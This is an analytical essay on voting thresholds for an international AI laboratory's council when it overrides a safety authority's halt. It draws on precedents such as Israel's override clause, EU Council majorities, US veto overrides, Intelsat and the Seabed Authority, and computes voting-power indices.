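Israelis have long argued over whether a governing coalition should be able to override a body meant to restrain it. The country has no single written constitution, but since a 1995 ruling its Supreme Court has been able to strike down laws that conflict with the country's Basic Laws. After the November 2022 election, the parties forming Benjamin Netanyahu's government wanted the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to be able to override the court in such cases. Maanit (2022), in *Passing override clause would severely hamper democracy, legal experts say*, reported jurists' warnings that letting 61 of the Knesset's 120 members do this would essentially abolish the separation of powers.

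Any government with a working majority has about 61 votes. The Israel Democracy Institute, which opposed the clause, pointed out that Israel has no second chamber, federal system or separately elected executive president, so the court is the only restraint on the majority. In *The High Stakes Israeli Debate over the Override* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Rivka Weill added that the coalition partners had particular cases in mind. One party wanted its leader to serve as a minister despite a conviction for tax fraud. Two wanted to restore an exemption from military service for ultra-Orthodox men, and another wanted to legalise settlements built on private Palestinian land.

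The Hashiloach essay replies that 61 votes are hard to assemble in a mixed coalition, especially after judges have publicly declared a law unconstitutional. A simple majority could already have repealed the Basic Law on human dignity, but never did. The essay also argues that a higher threshold would make the override useless, because opposition parties vote against the government almost on principle, even on routine budgets, and would rarely supply the extra votes. A joint laboratory could have the same problem if it split into two blocs that habitually opposed each other's projects.

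Both sides appeal to an earlier clause but read it differently. In 1994 the Knesset gave itself the power to override one right, freedom of occupation, by an absolute majority of its members. Any law passed this way lapses after four years. The Hashiloach article notes that the court later struck down several laws for infringing this right and that the Knesset did not re-enact them, and takes this as a sign of restraint. Weill attributes the disuse to the people affected, mainly businesses, which do not challenge the laws because they are afraid of angering their customers. If she is right, the record is weak evidence of how a legislature would behave with a broader power and more to gain from using it.

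Many of the clause's opponents, including former Supreme Court president Aharon Barak, would have accepted an override as part of a wider constitutional bargain. They wanted it to require a supermajority large enough to need some opposition votes. Neither version became law in 2023. Netanyahu suspended the wider judicial reform that March after mass protests, and in June he told the Wall Street Journal he had dropped the override clause.

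The version put forward by the justice minister, Yariv Levin, would have made an override harder when the judges were more united, an idea that a laboratory could use. If a special majority of the judges struck down a law, the Knesset could pass it again, but only provisionally until the next Knesset confirmed it. If the judges were unanimous, the Knesset could not pass it again until after the next election. A council could similarly require six votes to override a halt when the safety authority's specialists were divided and seven when they all agreed. This would fit the calculation in the previous section, where the threshold rose from six votes to seven when the halt was more likely to be warranted.

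Levin's reform also shows how a coalition could get around a high threshold, because it would have given the government more influence over choosing judges. If five members of a laboratory's council can replace the head of the safety authority or cut its budget, a seven-vote override rule will not restrain them for long, since they can appoint someone who will withdraw the halt. Some Israeli drafts would also have let the Knesset shield laws from judicial review in advance, according to *Override clause (Israel)*. A council could do much the same by exempting a favoured project from halts before seeing any test results. The treaty would need to require at least as many votes for these decisions as for an override.

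The Hashiloach paper suggests holding at least one of the override votes by secret ballot, so that party discipline can't force the result. On a council, this would help prevent both coalition deals and vote selling, because coalition partners couldn't check whether a member had kept its promise to support them, and a government selling its vote couldn't prove that it had voted as agreed. The drawback is that no parliament or public could hold its own government responsible for a reckless restart.

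### The EU's safeguard for financial supervisors

A closer institutional precedent is the European Union's arrangement for its three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets. Under Article 38 of the regulations that set them up, an objecting government can take some of their binding decisions to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states vote. The article always uses a simple majority but reverses the default depending on the type of decision. The table is based on the banking authority's regulation as published by the European Union (2025).

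| | Decision settling a dispute between national authorities | Decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Government must object within | 2 weeks | 3 working days |
| Effect of the objection | Suspends the decision | Suspends the decision |
| Authority reconsiders | Within 1 month | No such step |
| Council votes | Within a further 2 months | Within 10 working days |
| Question for the Council | Whether to maintain the decision | Whether to revoke it |
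| Majority needed | Most of the votes cast | Most of the Council's members |
| If that majority is not reached | The decision ends | The decision takes effect again |

*Tasks and Powers of the Authority* (2011), the matching chapter for the securities authority, has the same majorities, deadlines and defaults.

In an emergency, it takes the votes of 14 of the EU's 27 governments to revoke the decision, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to keep it. In an ordinary dispute, abstentions don't count and a tie ends the decision. On a council of nine, lifting a halt would take five votes under the emergency rule. Under the dispute rule, a 4–4 vote with one abstention would lift it.

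A laboratory should not copy the suspension. In both procedures, a single government's objection stops the authority's decision from applying while the Council prepares to vote. If the decision were a halt, one government could restart a dangerous training run for two weeks before anyone voted. A laboratory could borrow the emergency deadline and default but keep the machines off in the meantime.

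The wording also leaves a gap when the Council never takes up the matter. The defaults apply when the Council has considered it and not reached the required majority. Article 38 obliges the Council to meet by the deadline but has no rule for what happens if it doesn't consider the matter. On a literal reading, the decision would stay suspended. A laboratory's treaty would need to cover that case, or a chair who wanted a halt lifted could lift it by not calling a meeting.

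The grounds for objecting are narrow. A government must claim that the decision impinges on its fiscal responsibilities, for example by forcing it to spend public money, and must explain clearly and specifically why. The article also prohibits abuse, particularly objections to decisions without a significant fiscal impact. The Council therefore does not formally decide whether the supervisors understood the banks correctly. A laboratory could similarly require members proposing an override to respond in writing to each safety reason for the halt, which would at least make a frivolous override easier to recognise.

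Governments have had few occasions to use Article 38. According to the European Commission's *Operation of the European Supervisory Authorities* (2014), by the end of 2013 the three authorities had issued no binding decisions under the powers Article 38 covers, and nobody had declared an emergency. The European Banking Authority's *Mediation* page lists only two binding decisions since then, in 2018 and 2023, and mentions no Council review of either. The Council has therefore probably never voted under Article 38 on a banking dispute, and the safeguard, though well designed, remains untested.

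The safeguard's disuse may have more to do with the authorities than with the safeguard itself. People consulted by the European Commission blamed unclear rules about when the authorities could impose a settlement, and board structures that discouraged action against national supervisors. The heads of those supervisors make up most of the boards' voting members. When the banking authority announced its first binding decision, it explained that it must attempt conciliation before it can impose a settlement (EBA, 2018), so some disputes may also have ended earlier. But a safety authority run by delegates of the member states might never order a halt that one of those states would dislike, and then the override threshold would hardly matter.

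### What a higher threshold costs

The standard way to think about thresholds between a simple majority and unanimity comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They asked what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side they would be on in later votes. That person would weigh external costs, the harm they suffer when others outvote them, against decision costs, the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. A higher threshold lowers external costs but raises decision costs. The best rule has the lowest total cost, and it isn't necessarily a simple majority.

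The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise steeply near unanimity because each remaining holdout becomes harder to replace. If the coalition of five needs a sixth vote, it can approach any of the four outsiders, and one that asks too much will lose the deal to another. If it needs eight votes, it must win over three of the four. If it needs all nine, it can't replace any outsider, so each can ask for as much as the restart is worth to the others.

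In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a member with a veto can protect itself from harm that others would impose on it collectively. An override complicates this because the safety authority has already ordered a halt, so a veto over the override protects a member only from the restart. A member whose project stands idle because of a mistaken halt also suffers from a decision it did not make, and a higher threshold makes that halt harder to lift.

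Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied a similar trade-off to international organisations in 2014. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises their work. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach, but fewer states can be outvoted and exploited. Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds in organisations whose members are more alike, because those members have less to fear from one another. They also predict lower thresholds among more patient states, perhaps because such states expect to be in the majority at other times.

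On this reasoning, a laboratory shared by seven wealthy European governments might accept a lower threshold than one that included both the United States and China. But similar countries can still have very different stakes in a halt. Two neighbouring democracies that agree on almost everything else may disagree about restarting a project if only one of them has paid for it.

Existing international organisations give founders a rough idea of which voting rules states accept. Forethought reports data from Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton, who studied about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Around 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. A joint AI laboratory would probably be small and concerned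 with security, so its founders may well start by demanding unanimity.

These figures do not show how common a two-thirds threshold is, because the categories do not separate it from other majority rules. An organisation may also use different rules for different decisions. The World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus and can fall back on a majority vote if consensus fails, but its rules require a three-quarters majority to waive a member's obligations. Forethought's overview is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models, so its percentages are best treated as approximate. They also show only which rules states have agreed to, not how well those rules have worked.

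Forethought mentions one survey that comes closer to measuring performance. People who worked at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems, while independent secretariats made them better. For a laboratory, this tentatively supports an independent safety authority combined with an override threshold short of unanimity. But the survey measured opinions, and the organisations that adopted consensus may already have faced harder problems.

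### Blocs under a seven-vote rule

Since 2008, Israel's nine-member committee for choosing judges has needed seven votes to appoint a Supreme Court justice. Three members are judges and three come from the governing coalition, so on paper each group can block an appointment. According to the Hashiloach essay, the game theorist Robert Aumann warned legislators that this would not make the groups equal, because politicians often vote separately while the judges stick together. He put the judges' share of the power at about 43%.

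The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, gives the same figure. Here the three judges count as a single player and the other six members as separate players, and all seven join a coalition in random order. The judges provide the deciding votes if four, five or six others have already joined. That happens in three of the seven equally likely positions, or 43% of the time. If the three judges voted independently, they would together have a third of the power.

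A united bloc of three scores 43% on the index whether the threshold is five or six votes, because the index counts the power to help pass a measure as well as the power to block one. But to block a measure, the bloc needs two allies at five votes, one at six and none at seven. Founders who expect three governments to vote together would therefore give them a joint veto by choosing seven votes over six.

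A laboratory could easily have both a coalition of five, which is a reason to require seven votes, and a disciplined bloc of three, which is a reason to require six. A threshold that changes over time might ease the problem. Forethought reports that under the interim agreements of the satellite organisation Intelsat, important decisions needed the support of the United States plus members with 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days, the 12.5% requirement dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European support.

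A laboratory could require seven votes to override a halt in the first two months and six after that. A mistaken halt does more harm the longer it lasts, although the evidence against the model does not weaken just because time passes. If the expected harm from keeping a mistaken halt quadruples, a burden of proof of 40 falls to 10, and the required number of votes falls from seven to six. However, a coalition with six votes might wait instead of looking for a seventh. The reduction should therefore apply only if the safety authority has had time to repeat its tests, and it should not apply to irreversible steps such as releasing a model's weights.

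### How often two-thirds majorities are found

The longest record of a two-thirds override comes from the United States. When the president vetoes a bill and returns it to Congress, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. Between 1789 and January 2025, presidents returned a little over 1,500 bills, and Congress overrode 112, or about 7%. These figures exclude pocket vetoes, which happen when Congress has adjourned and cannot vote again.

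The bills that presidents veto are not a random sample of the bills they dislike, so the 93% figure doesn't measure how often a two-thirds rule protects a decision. Presidents have little reason to veto a bill if they expect Congress to override them. Congress can drop or rewrite a bill when the president threatens a veto, and its leaders may not schedule an override vote they expect to lose.

The same selection would affect a laboratory's record. If a safety authority halted only projects that no large coalition cared about, the council would almost never override it. An outside observer might think the council respected the authority, when the authority had stopped doing its job. A useful record would also have to include halts that specialists recommended but the authority did not order.

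The override rate has also varied widely under the same rule. Congress overrode 15 of Andrew Johnson's 21 regular vetoes in the 1860s, when his opponents dominated both houses, but only nine of Franklin Roosevelt's 372. A two-thirds threshold gives strong protection, but very little once one side has two-thirds of the votes. Founders choosing a threshold should therefore first consider the largest group of members likely to vote together. If that group has six of the nine votes, a six-vote threshold protects a halt from them no better than a simple majority would.

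### Does protection make an authority bolder?

The European Commission recommends sanctions against governments that run excessive deficits. In 2011 the EU adopted a rule that protects the Commission in this role much as a high override threshold would. Before then, a qualified majority of finance ministers had to support each step. In 2003 the Commission failed to get that majority for stronger action against France and Germany, the two largest euro-area economies, so they escaped it.

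The European Union's Regulation 1173/2011 uses a reverse qualified majority for new sanctions intended, according to its recitals, to make budgetary surveillance in the euro area more effective and credible. When the Commission recommends a fine under the regulation, the Council is deemed to have adopted it unless a qualified majority of the ministers entitled to vote rejects it within ten days. The EU counts that majority by both countries and population. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection also goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

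Under the reversal, a sanction stands unless the council votes it down, just as a halt stands until the council lifts it. On a council of nine with a two-thirds requirement, four governments could keep either in place by not voting against it.

The rule faced a prominent test in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of the country's annual output, but could reduce or cancel it. It recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic environment, the two countries' reforms and the requests they had submitted. The Council accepted the recommendation in August.

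The Commission had strong protection against being overruled and chose not to impose a penalty. The reverse majority did not cause that leniency, since the regulation explicitly allowed it and there were economic arguments for it. But the rule protected the Commission's lenient recommendation as it would have protected a severe one, because ministers who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change it. An override threshold helps even less when the safety authority is too reluctant to halt, because the council has nothing to vote on if the authority never orders a halt.

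Strong protection against an override could encourage an enforcing body, because it can expect its decisions to survive. It could also make the body more careful, because it can no longer propose something harsh and leave ministers to soften it. The outcome in 2016 fits the second explanation, but it also fits ordinary political pressure on the Commission. The financial supervisors fit neither explanation very neatly, since only a simple-majority threshold protected them from the Council and they too made very few binding decisions. People consulted for the European Commission's 2014 review mentioned the deterrent effect of the supervisors' powers as one reason, which suggests that the threat of a binding decision may have led some national authorities to settle. The European Commission's *On the operation of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs)* (2022) again noted that the procedure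 for breaches of EU law, one of the supervisors' strongest tools, had been used very little.

A safety authority has a reason to be somewhat more cautious about ordering halts if they are hard to reverse. Suppose the authority considers missing a real danger as bad as 100 days of needless delay. If a mistaken halt would last ten days, it should order a halt whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10/(100 + 10), or about 9%. If a high override threshold means that a mistaken halt would last 60 days, the figure rises to 60/(100 + 60), or about 38%. A conscientious authority would then let some training runs continue that it would otherwise have stopped to investigate.

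The calculation depends on how long a mistaken halt lasts, which the threshold only partly determines. If the safety authority can lift its own halts and has the staff to repeat its tests within days, most mistakes will end without a council vote. The authority can then stop a run on fairly weak evidence, even if an override takes seven votes.

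## Do double majorities protect both large and small members?

The members of a joint laboratory would probably pay very unequal shares, and a government that provides 40% of the money is unlikely to accept the same vote as one that provides 5%. Organisations that spend their members' money often weight votes for this reason. ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contribution. According to Forethought's overview, the European Union has 45% of the vote and each other member has 10%. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, did not adopt weighted votes, and the United States never joined, apparently for that reason.

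Smaller states have the opposite worry, that if votes are weighted by financial contribution, the biggest contributors can restart a training run whatever the others think. The same overview lists a higher risk of exploitation and lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting. Lower compliance would matter in a laboratory with data centres in several countries.

A double majority requires the support of a set share of members, which gives small members a say, and a set share of votes, which does the same for large ones. For example, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries can amend its founding agreement only with the approval of three-fifths of its members, who must together hold four-fifths of the votes.

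Suppose that on the council of nine, state A pays 40% of the budget, B pays 15%, C and D pay 10% each, and the other five pay 5% each. If an override needs only a majority of members, the five smallest payers can lift a halt, although together they pay only 25% of the budget. If it needs only members who pay more than half of the budget, A and B can lift a halt by themselves. If it needs both, neither group can lift a halt alone.

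### What the second count costs

Requiring a majority on a second count can reduce the number of coalitions able to lift a halt but cannot increase it. Any group that could block an override under either count alone can still block it when both apply. Whatever the two counts measure, a double majority therefore makes frivolous overrides harder, but it also makes it easier for members to block an override until they win concessions.

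Nine members can divide into yes and no votes in 512 ways. A five-member rule lifts the halt in 256 of them and a funding rule in 244, but only 169 satisfy both. Requiring both reduces the smallest group that can keep the halt in place from the five members needed under the five-member rule to two, because A and any one of B, C and D together provide at least half of the money.

The double majority gives the council less protection than it may expect, because the five largest payers provide 80% of the budget and can meet both conditions on their own. They may also have the most reason to hurry, since they are paying for most of the idle machines. The funding condition stops only coalitions of small payers. To restrain the large ones, founders would have to require votes from more members.

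The table below returns to members who vote on the evidence, each independently right 70% of the time.

| An override needs | Blocking group | Warranted halts lifted | Mistaken halts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Six members | 4 | 2.5% | 27% |
| More than half of the funding | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Five members and more than half of the funding | 2 | 5.9% | 29% |

The plain six-vote rule beats this double majority in every column. The double majority gives extra weight to A's opinion, but in this example A is no better a judge than the other members. When A misreads the evidence and votes no, the override usually fails even if most of the other members read it correctly.

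A large payer might employ better specialists and so deserve a bigger vote. The formula used earlier for independent judges weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the member's probability of being right. A member that is right 90% of the time should therefore have about 2.6 times the vote of one that is right 70% of the time. To deserve eight times the vote of a small payer that is right 70% of the time, A would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Weighting votes by contribution may be necessary to get A to join, but it is hard to defend as a way of making better safety decisions.

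### How often one vote decides

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting the coalitions that can pass a proposal with the member but not without it. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all the members' counts.

In the early years of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. *Voting in the European Union* counts 14 winning coalitions out of a possible 64.

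Eight of these contain all three large states, whose 12 votes are enough however the other three vote. The other six contain two large states plus Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. France belongs to 12 of the 14, and ten of those would fail without it.

| | Votes each | Share of votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
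| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

Luxembourg had no influence under the 12-vote threshold. Every other member had an even number of votes, so the others could never total exactly 11 and need Luxembourg's single vote. With a threshold of 11, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever two large states and either Belgium or the Netherlands voted yes. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) credits Brams and Affuso with probably the first academic demonstration of this, in 1976, when the rule was no longer in force. Before joining a laboratory, a small state should calculate whether its votes could ever be decisive.

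On the council of nine, the double majority gives A an index of 33%. Of the 169 coalitions that can lift a halt, 157 (93%) would fail without A, compared with 27% of coalitions under the five-member rule. B pays three times as much as each of the smallest members, but its index is only slightly higher, at 8.6% compared with 8.2%. The double majority therefore protects the largest payer, and the small ones as a group, but does little for a member in between. Kovács and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kóczy, that the EU's current voting rules hurt medium-sized countries.

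The index treats every coalition as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. Its values can also shift unexpectedly when membership changes. Kovács and colleagues calculate that if six Western Balkan states joined the EU, its smallest members would gain power even though their share of the total would fall. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would have less power than it has now.

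### The EU Council and its four blockers

The best-known double majority is the one ministers use to pass most EU laws. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal needs the support of 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

The EU Council's double-majority rule is demanding. When the EU had 28 members, about 30 million of the 268 million possible coalitions could pass a proposal, according to *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015). If every government had voted by coin toss, about 11% of proposals would have passed.

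The required share of states rises from 55% to 72%, or 20 of 27, when the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. On a laboratory council of nine, the same shares would mean five and seven members. Founders who want the council to approve every restart could require five votes when the safety authority recommends restarting and seven when it objects.

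The population count alone would let three large states block a law if together they had more than 35% of the EU's people. The EU therefore requires at least four states to block, so a proposal passes if only three object, whatever their population. Unlike a second condition, this clause adds to the coalitions that can pass a proposal.

The EU's requirement that a blocking minority include at least four states adds very few winning coalitions. Kovács and colleagues report only 19 coalitions of 24 states that fall short of 65% of the population. There are 2,925 ways to choose the three states left out, so the clause stops fewer than one trio in a hundred from blocking. *Brexit* (2018) found ten such cases in the EU of 28, and *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) treats the effect as negligible. But these counts weight every trio equally, and the clause matters a great deal to three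 large states that together hold more than 35% of the population, because they could block a proposal without it.

A minimum of four blockers would have a much larger effect on the council of nine, because four is 44% of nine members but only 15% of 27. Any six members could lift a halt, however little they paid. A would need three allies instead of one to block an override. If members vote on the evidence, the share of mistaken halts kept would fall from 29% to 18%, while the share of warranted halts lifted would rise from 5.9% to 6.6%. Overall, the minimum would improve decisions if the burden of proof is below about 15 and worsen them if it is higher.

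The large payers would probably object, because the six smallest contributors, who provide 35% of the budget, could restart a run against the wishes of the governments that provide the other 65%. The funding count would then matter only when exactly five members vote yes, because those five would have to include A.

The EU has a more adaptable version for votes in which some states do not take part. The minimum number of blockers is the smallest number of participating states that could hold more than 35% of the participating population, plus one. If the council of nine applied this rule to funding, the minimum would be three, because A and one of the next three payers can already block. This would only reduce the share of mistaken halts the council keeps from 29% to 26%, and 90% of the coalitions able to lift a halt would still need A.

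Requiring a minimum number of blockers also does little to stop a rich member from blocking a decision. A government that pays 40% of the budget can offer a lot to governments that pay 5% each, such as a data centre or support for a favourite project. If the minimum is three blockers, it needs to persuade only two of them.

### Overriding experts at the Seabed Authority

The closest treaty precedent for outvoting a technical body comes from deep-sea mining. The International Seabed Authority has a Council of 36 states and a Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews each application to explore or mine. Under the agreement the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1994, the Council must approve a plan the commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers, reject it. If the Council takes no decision within a set period,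 normally 60 days, the plan is treated as approved.

Three of the chambers have four members each. One represents major consumers or importers of the minerals, one represents the largest investors in seabed mining, and one represents major exporters of the same minerals from land. Developing states elected on other grounds form a fourth chamber.

If all 36 members voted, it would take 13 to block a plain two-thirds majority. Under the chamber system, two votes in a four-member chamber are enough to stop the Council from rejecting a plan (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023). Two of the largest investors could save a mining project that the other 34 members opposed. Pew says that two abstentions would have the same effect, but the agreement counts only members "present and voting", so this depends on whether an abstaining member counts as voting.

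The strict rule protects the commission's recommendation only when it favors approval. If the commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary rule for matters of substance, which requires two-thirds of the members voting and no majority against in any chamber. The Council can therefore approve a plan the commission opposes despite a 2–2 split in one chamber, though the same split would prevent it from rejecting a plan the commission supports.

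A safety halt is a negative decision by experts, so it would get the weaker of these protections if a laboratory copied the agreement unchanged. To give a halt the stronger protection, the treaty would have to require a majority in every chamber to vote for the override.

Suppose the council of nine had three chambers of three, and an override needed two votes in each. With members who are right 70% of the time, the council would lift 1.0% of warranted halts and keep 52% of mistaken ones. A plain seven-vote rule would lift 0.4% and keep 54%. The chambers would cause almost as much needless delay as the seven-vote rule and more than twice as many dangerous restarts. They would also make hostage-taking easier, because two members of the same chamber could block an override, while the seven-vote rule would require three members to block one.

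According to records that Pew Charitable Trusts quotes, the Seabed Authority's negotiators deferred to the commission so that states could not shut out applicants it had found qualified under the Authority's rules. The Council would adopt objective criteria, the commission would apply them, and the Council would then find it hard to make an exception for political reasons.

By 2023 the Council still had no rules for commercial mining, and one member state had announced that it would sponsor an application anyway. Germany and the Netherlands suggested that the Council could instruct the commission to report on such an application without recommending approval or disapproval. The strict voting rule would then never apply. China and Norway objected that this would erode the commission's independence. Pew, which supported the proposal, replied that under the treaty the commission is an organ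 of the Council and must follow the Council's directives.

A laboratory's members could easily have the same argument. A high threshold for overriding a halt is easier to justify when the safety authority applies criteria the council adopted beforehand. But instructing the authority not to order certain halts would have the same effect as exempting a project in advance, so it too should take at least as many votes as an override.

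### Intelsat's falling threshold

Intelsat's founders used a single weighted vote to balance one dominant payer against its allies. The interim agreement of 1964 gave each signatory votes equal to its percentage share of the investment, called its quota. In the text printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States has 61 of the 100 votes, the European signatories together have 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together have 8.5.

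Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. On fourteen listed matters, supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. The United States could not reach that threshold with Canada, Australia and Japan alone, so it needed at least one European partner.

The drop in the margin after 60 days, mentioned in the previous section, applied to only four of the fourteen matters. It reduced the margin to 8.5 votes and the threshold to 69.5, exactly the combined votes of the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Britain had 8.4 votes, 0.1 too few to supply the margin by itself.

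Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the reduction prevented the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently, while the United States still needed some allied support. Most decisions were unanimous. The rule may have encouraged agreement, or the members may rarely have disagreed about much, so the record provides little evidence of how the reduction would work in a serious dispute.

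A falling threshold for overriding a safety halt would limit what some holdouts could demand. Ten days into a halt, a group whose blocking power ends on day 60 can threaten only 50 more days of delay, whereas a group whose blocking power never expired could threaten to keep the project idle indefinitely.

The limit would not apply to the largest payer. All the other members together had 39 votes, far below either threshold, so the United States' veto was as strong on day 61 as on day one. A laboratory that copied the rule would weaken only its smaller members' vetoes.

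It would also weaken the halt. For Intelsat, a delay in choosing a satellite or signing a contract had no benefit, but a halt gives the specialists time to find out what is wrong. A dominant payer with a few close allies could wait, like the six-vote coalition in the previous section.

The margin fell only for the type of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches, all of which could hold up construction. It stayed at 12.5 for the general standards for approving ground stations. A laboratory could similarly let the threshold fall for restarting a particular training run, but not for changing the standards by which the safety authority judges such runs.

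### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill drew on these rules for "Intelsat for AGI", a draft that Forethought published in January 2026. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. The draft reserves 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Voting power would be proportional to equity, but companies that buy equity would get no vote.

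Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main text, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The missing condition could matter a great deal. If the United States has 52% of the votes, it needs partners for a major decision under either version. But the draft does not explain what happens to the votes attached to equity that companies hold or that nobody has bought. If those votes don't count and only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. If the 10% reserved for other countries also carries votes, it has 52 of 77, still slightly more than two-thirds. In both cases, the appendix would let the United States take even major decisions alone until other countries had bought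 enough equity, while the main text would always require the support of five other founders.

In both versions, the list of major decisions includes deployment but not lifting a safety halt. Read literally, this lets a simple majority override a halt, so the United States could restart a halted run by itself. That reading is inferred from an omission, and the draft gives some support for a stricter one. It requires a supermajority to adopt a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for when development may continue, and it counts enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision. If the policy set the conditions for a restart, the other founders could argue that ignoring them also required a two-thirds vote.

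On a literal reading, the United States could resume training alone but would need partners to release the resulting model. The stronger protection would therefore apply at release, although OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents before the models were released. A treaty could extend that protection to training by adding overrides of any safety halt to the list.

Wherever the draft requires two-thirds of the votes, the United States could abuse the threshold by blocking a decision alone, because all the other members together have at most 48%. Any four founders could also block under the main text. Requiring at least two members to block a decision would force the United States to find an ally, but MacAskill chose the 52% share to make the project acceptable to Washington, which might not join without a veto. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he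 concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population but suggests that it may be the best available.

The draft also contains a technical safeguard that could matter more than the vote. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which can split a key into nine parts so that any six can rebuild it and any five reveal nothing.

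He intends this to stop the United States from taking over the project, but it could also enforce a halt. If the staff locked a model's weights whenever the safety authority stopped its training, the United States could win the vote to restart but could not continue without key parts from five other founders. Any four founders could then also keep a repaired model out of use by withholding their parts.

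## Does unanimity let one member block a justified restart?

In MacAskill's design, four founders would have to act together to withhold the key to a repaired model. If the council of nine can lift a halt only by unanimity, one government can block a restart alone. It can do so because it believes the restart would endanger its people, but it could also block a restart it believes is safe and ask for something in return for its vote.

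### The case for a veto

The case for unanimity starts with the risk to countries that vote against a restart. If the restarted model escapes the laboratory's control or helps someone make a weapon, the damage may well reach them. A majority that outvotes a member on the budget can compensate it later, but it could hardly compensate a country for a catastrophe. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) traces the general argument, that only unanimity ensures a group's actions leave no member worse off, to the economist Knut Wicksell and to Buchanan and Tullock.

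States may also join more readily if nobody can outvote them. A government deciding whether to put money, chips and scientists into a laboratory can't foresee the votes it will face in ten years, and a veto lets it join without having to predict them. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report in *The unanimity trap*, a Euronews explainer, that defenders of the EU's veto value it for giving joint decisions democratic legitimacy and small states the same power as large ones.

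The right to leave can partly replace a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where states decided by majority or weighted voting than where they decided unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance that persuades weaker states to join. This is poor insurance for a safety halt, because a state that leaves after losing a vote can stop paying for the laboratory, but the restarted model can still harm it.

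### Will outvoted members comply?

International organisations usually cannot force an outvoted government to carry out a decision. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule works best when members comply only if it is in their interest.

In the 2003 version of the model, a joint action succeeds only if all *n* members take part, and then each receives a benefit *b*. Taking part costs *s* for a member that supports the action and *o* for one that opposes it, with *s* < *b* < *o*. The members choose a voting rule before they know which side they will be on. If a court could enforce the result, they would want the action to go ahead whenever its total benefit exceeded its total cost. That requires at least *n*(*o* − *b*)/(*o* − *s*) yes votes, rounded up.

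Without a court, an outvoted member can refuse to take part and save *o* − *b*. The model assumes that cooperation then ends for good. The member therefore complies only if

*o* − *b* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × *U*(*q*),

where *U*(*q*) is what each member expects to gain from a future decision when *q* votes are needed, and δ measures how much the member values the next decision compared with this one. δ is low if governments are impatient, if they expect to lose office soon, or if the organisation rarely makes decisions.

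For the council of nine, suppose *b* is 1, *s* is 0.4 and *o* is 1.9. The best enforceable threshold is six votes. If each member independently has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, the six-vote rule is worth about 0.19 per decision to each member. An outvoted member is better off by 0.9 if it refuses to take part, so it complies only if δ is at least 0.83. If δ is lower, Maggi and Morelli's answer is to require all nine votes.

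Requiring seven or eight votes would not solve the problem, because an outvoted member would still save 0.9 by defecting. Only unanimity ensures that no member is outvoted. However, the nine members rarely all agree, so unanimity is worth only 0.024 per decision in this example, about an eighth as much as the six-vote rule.

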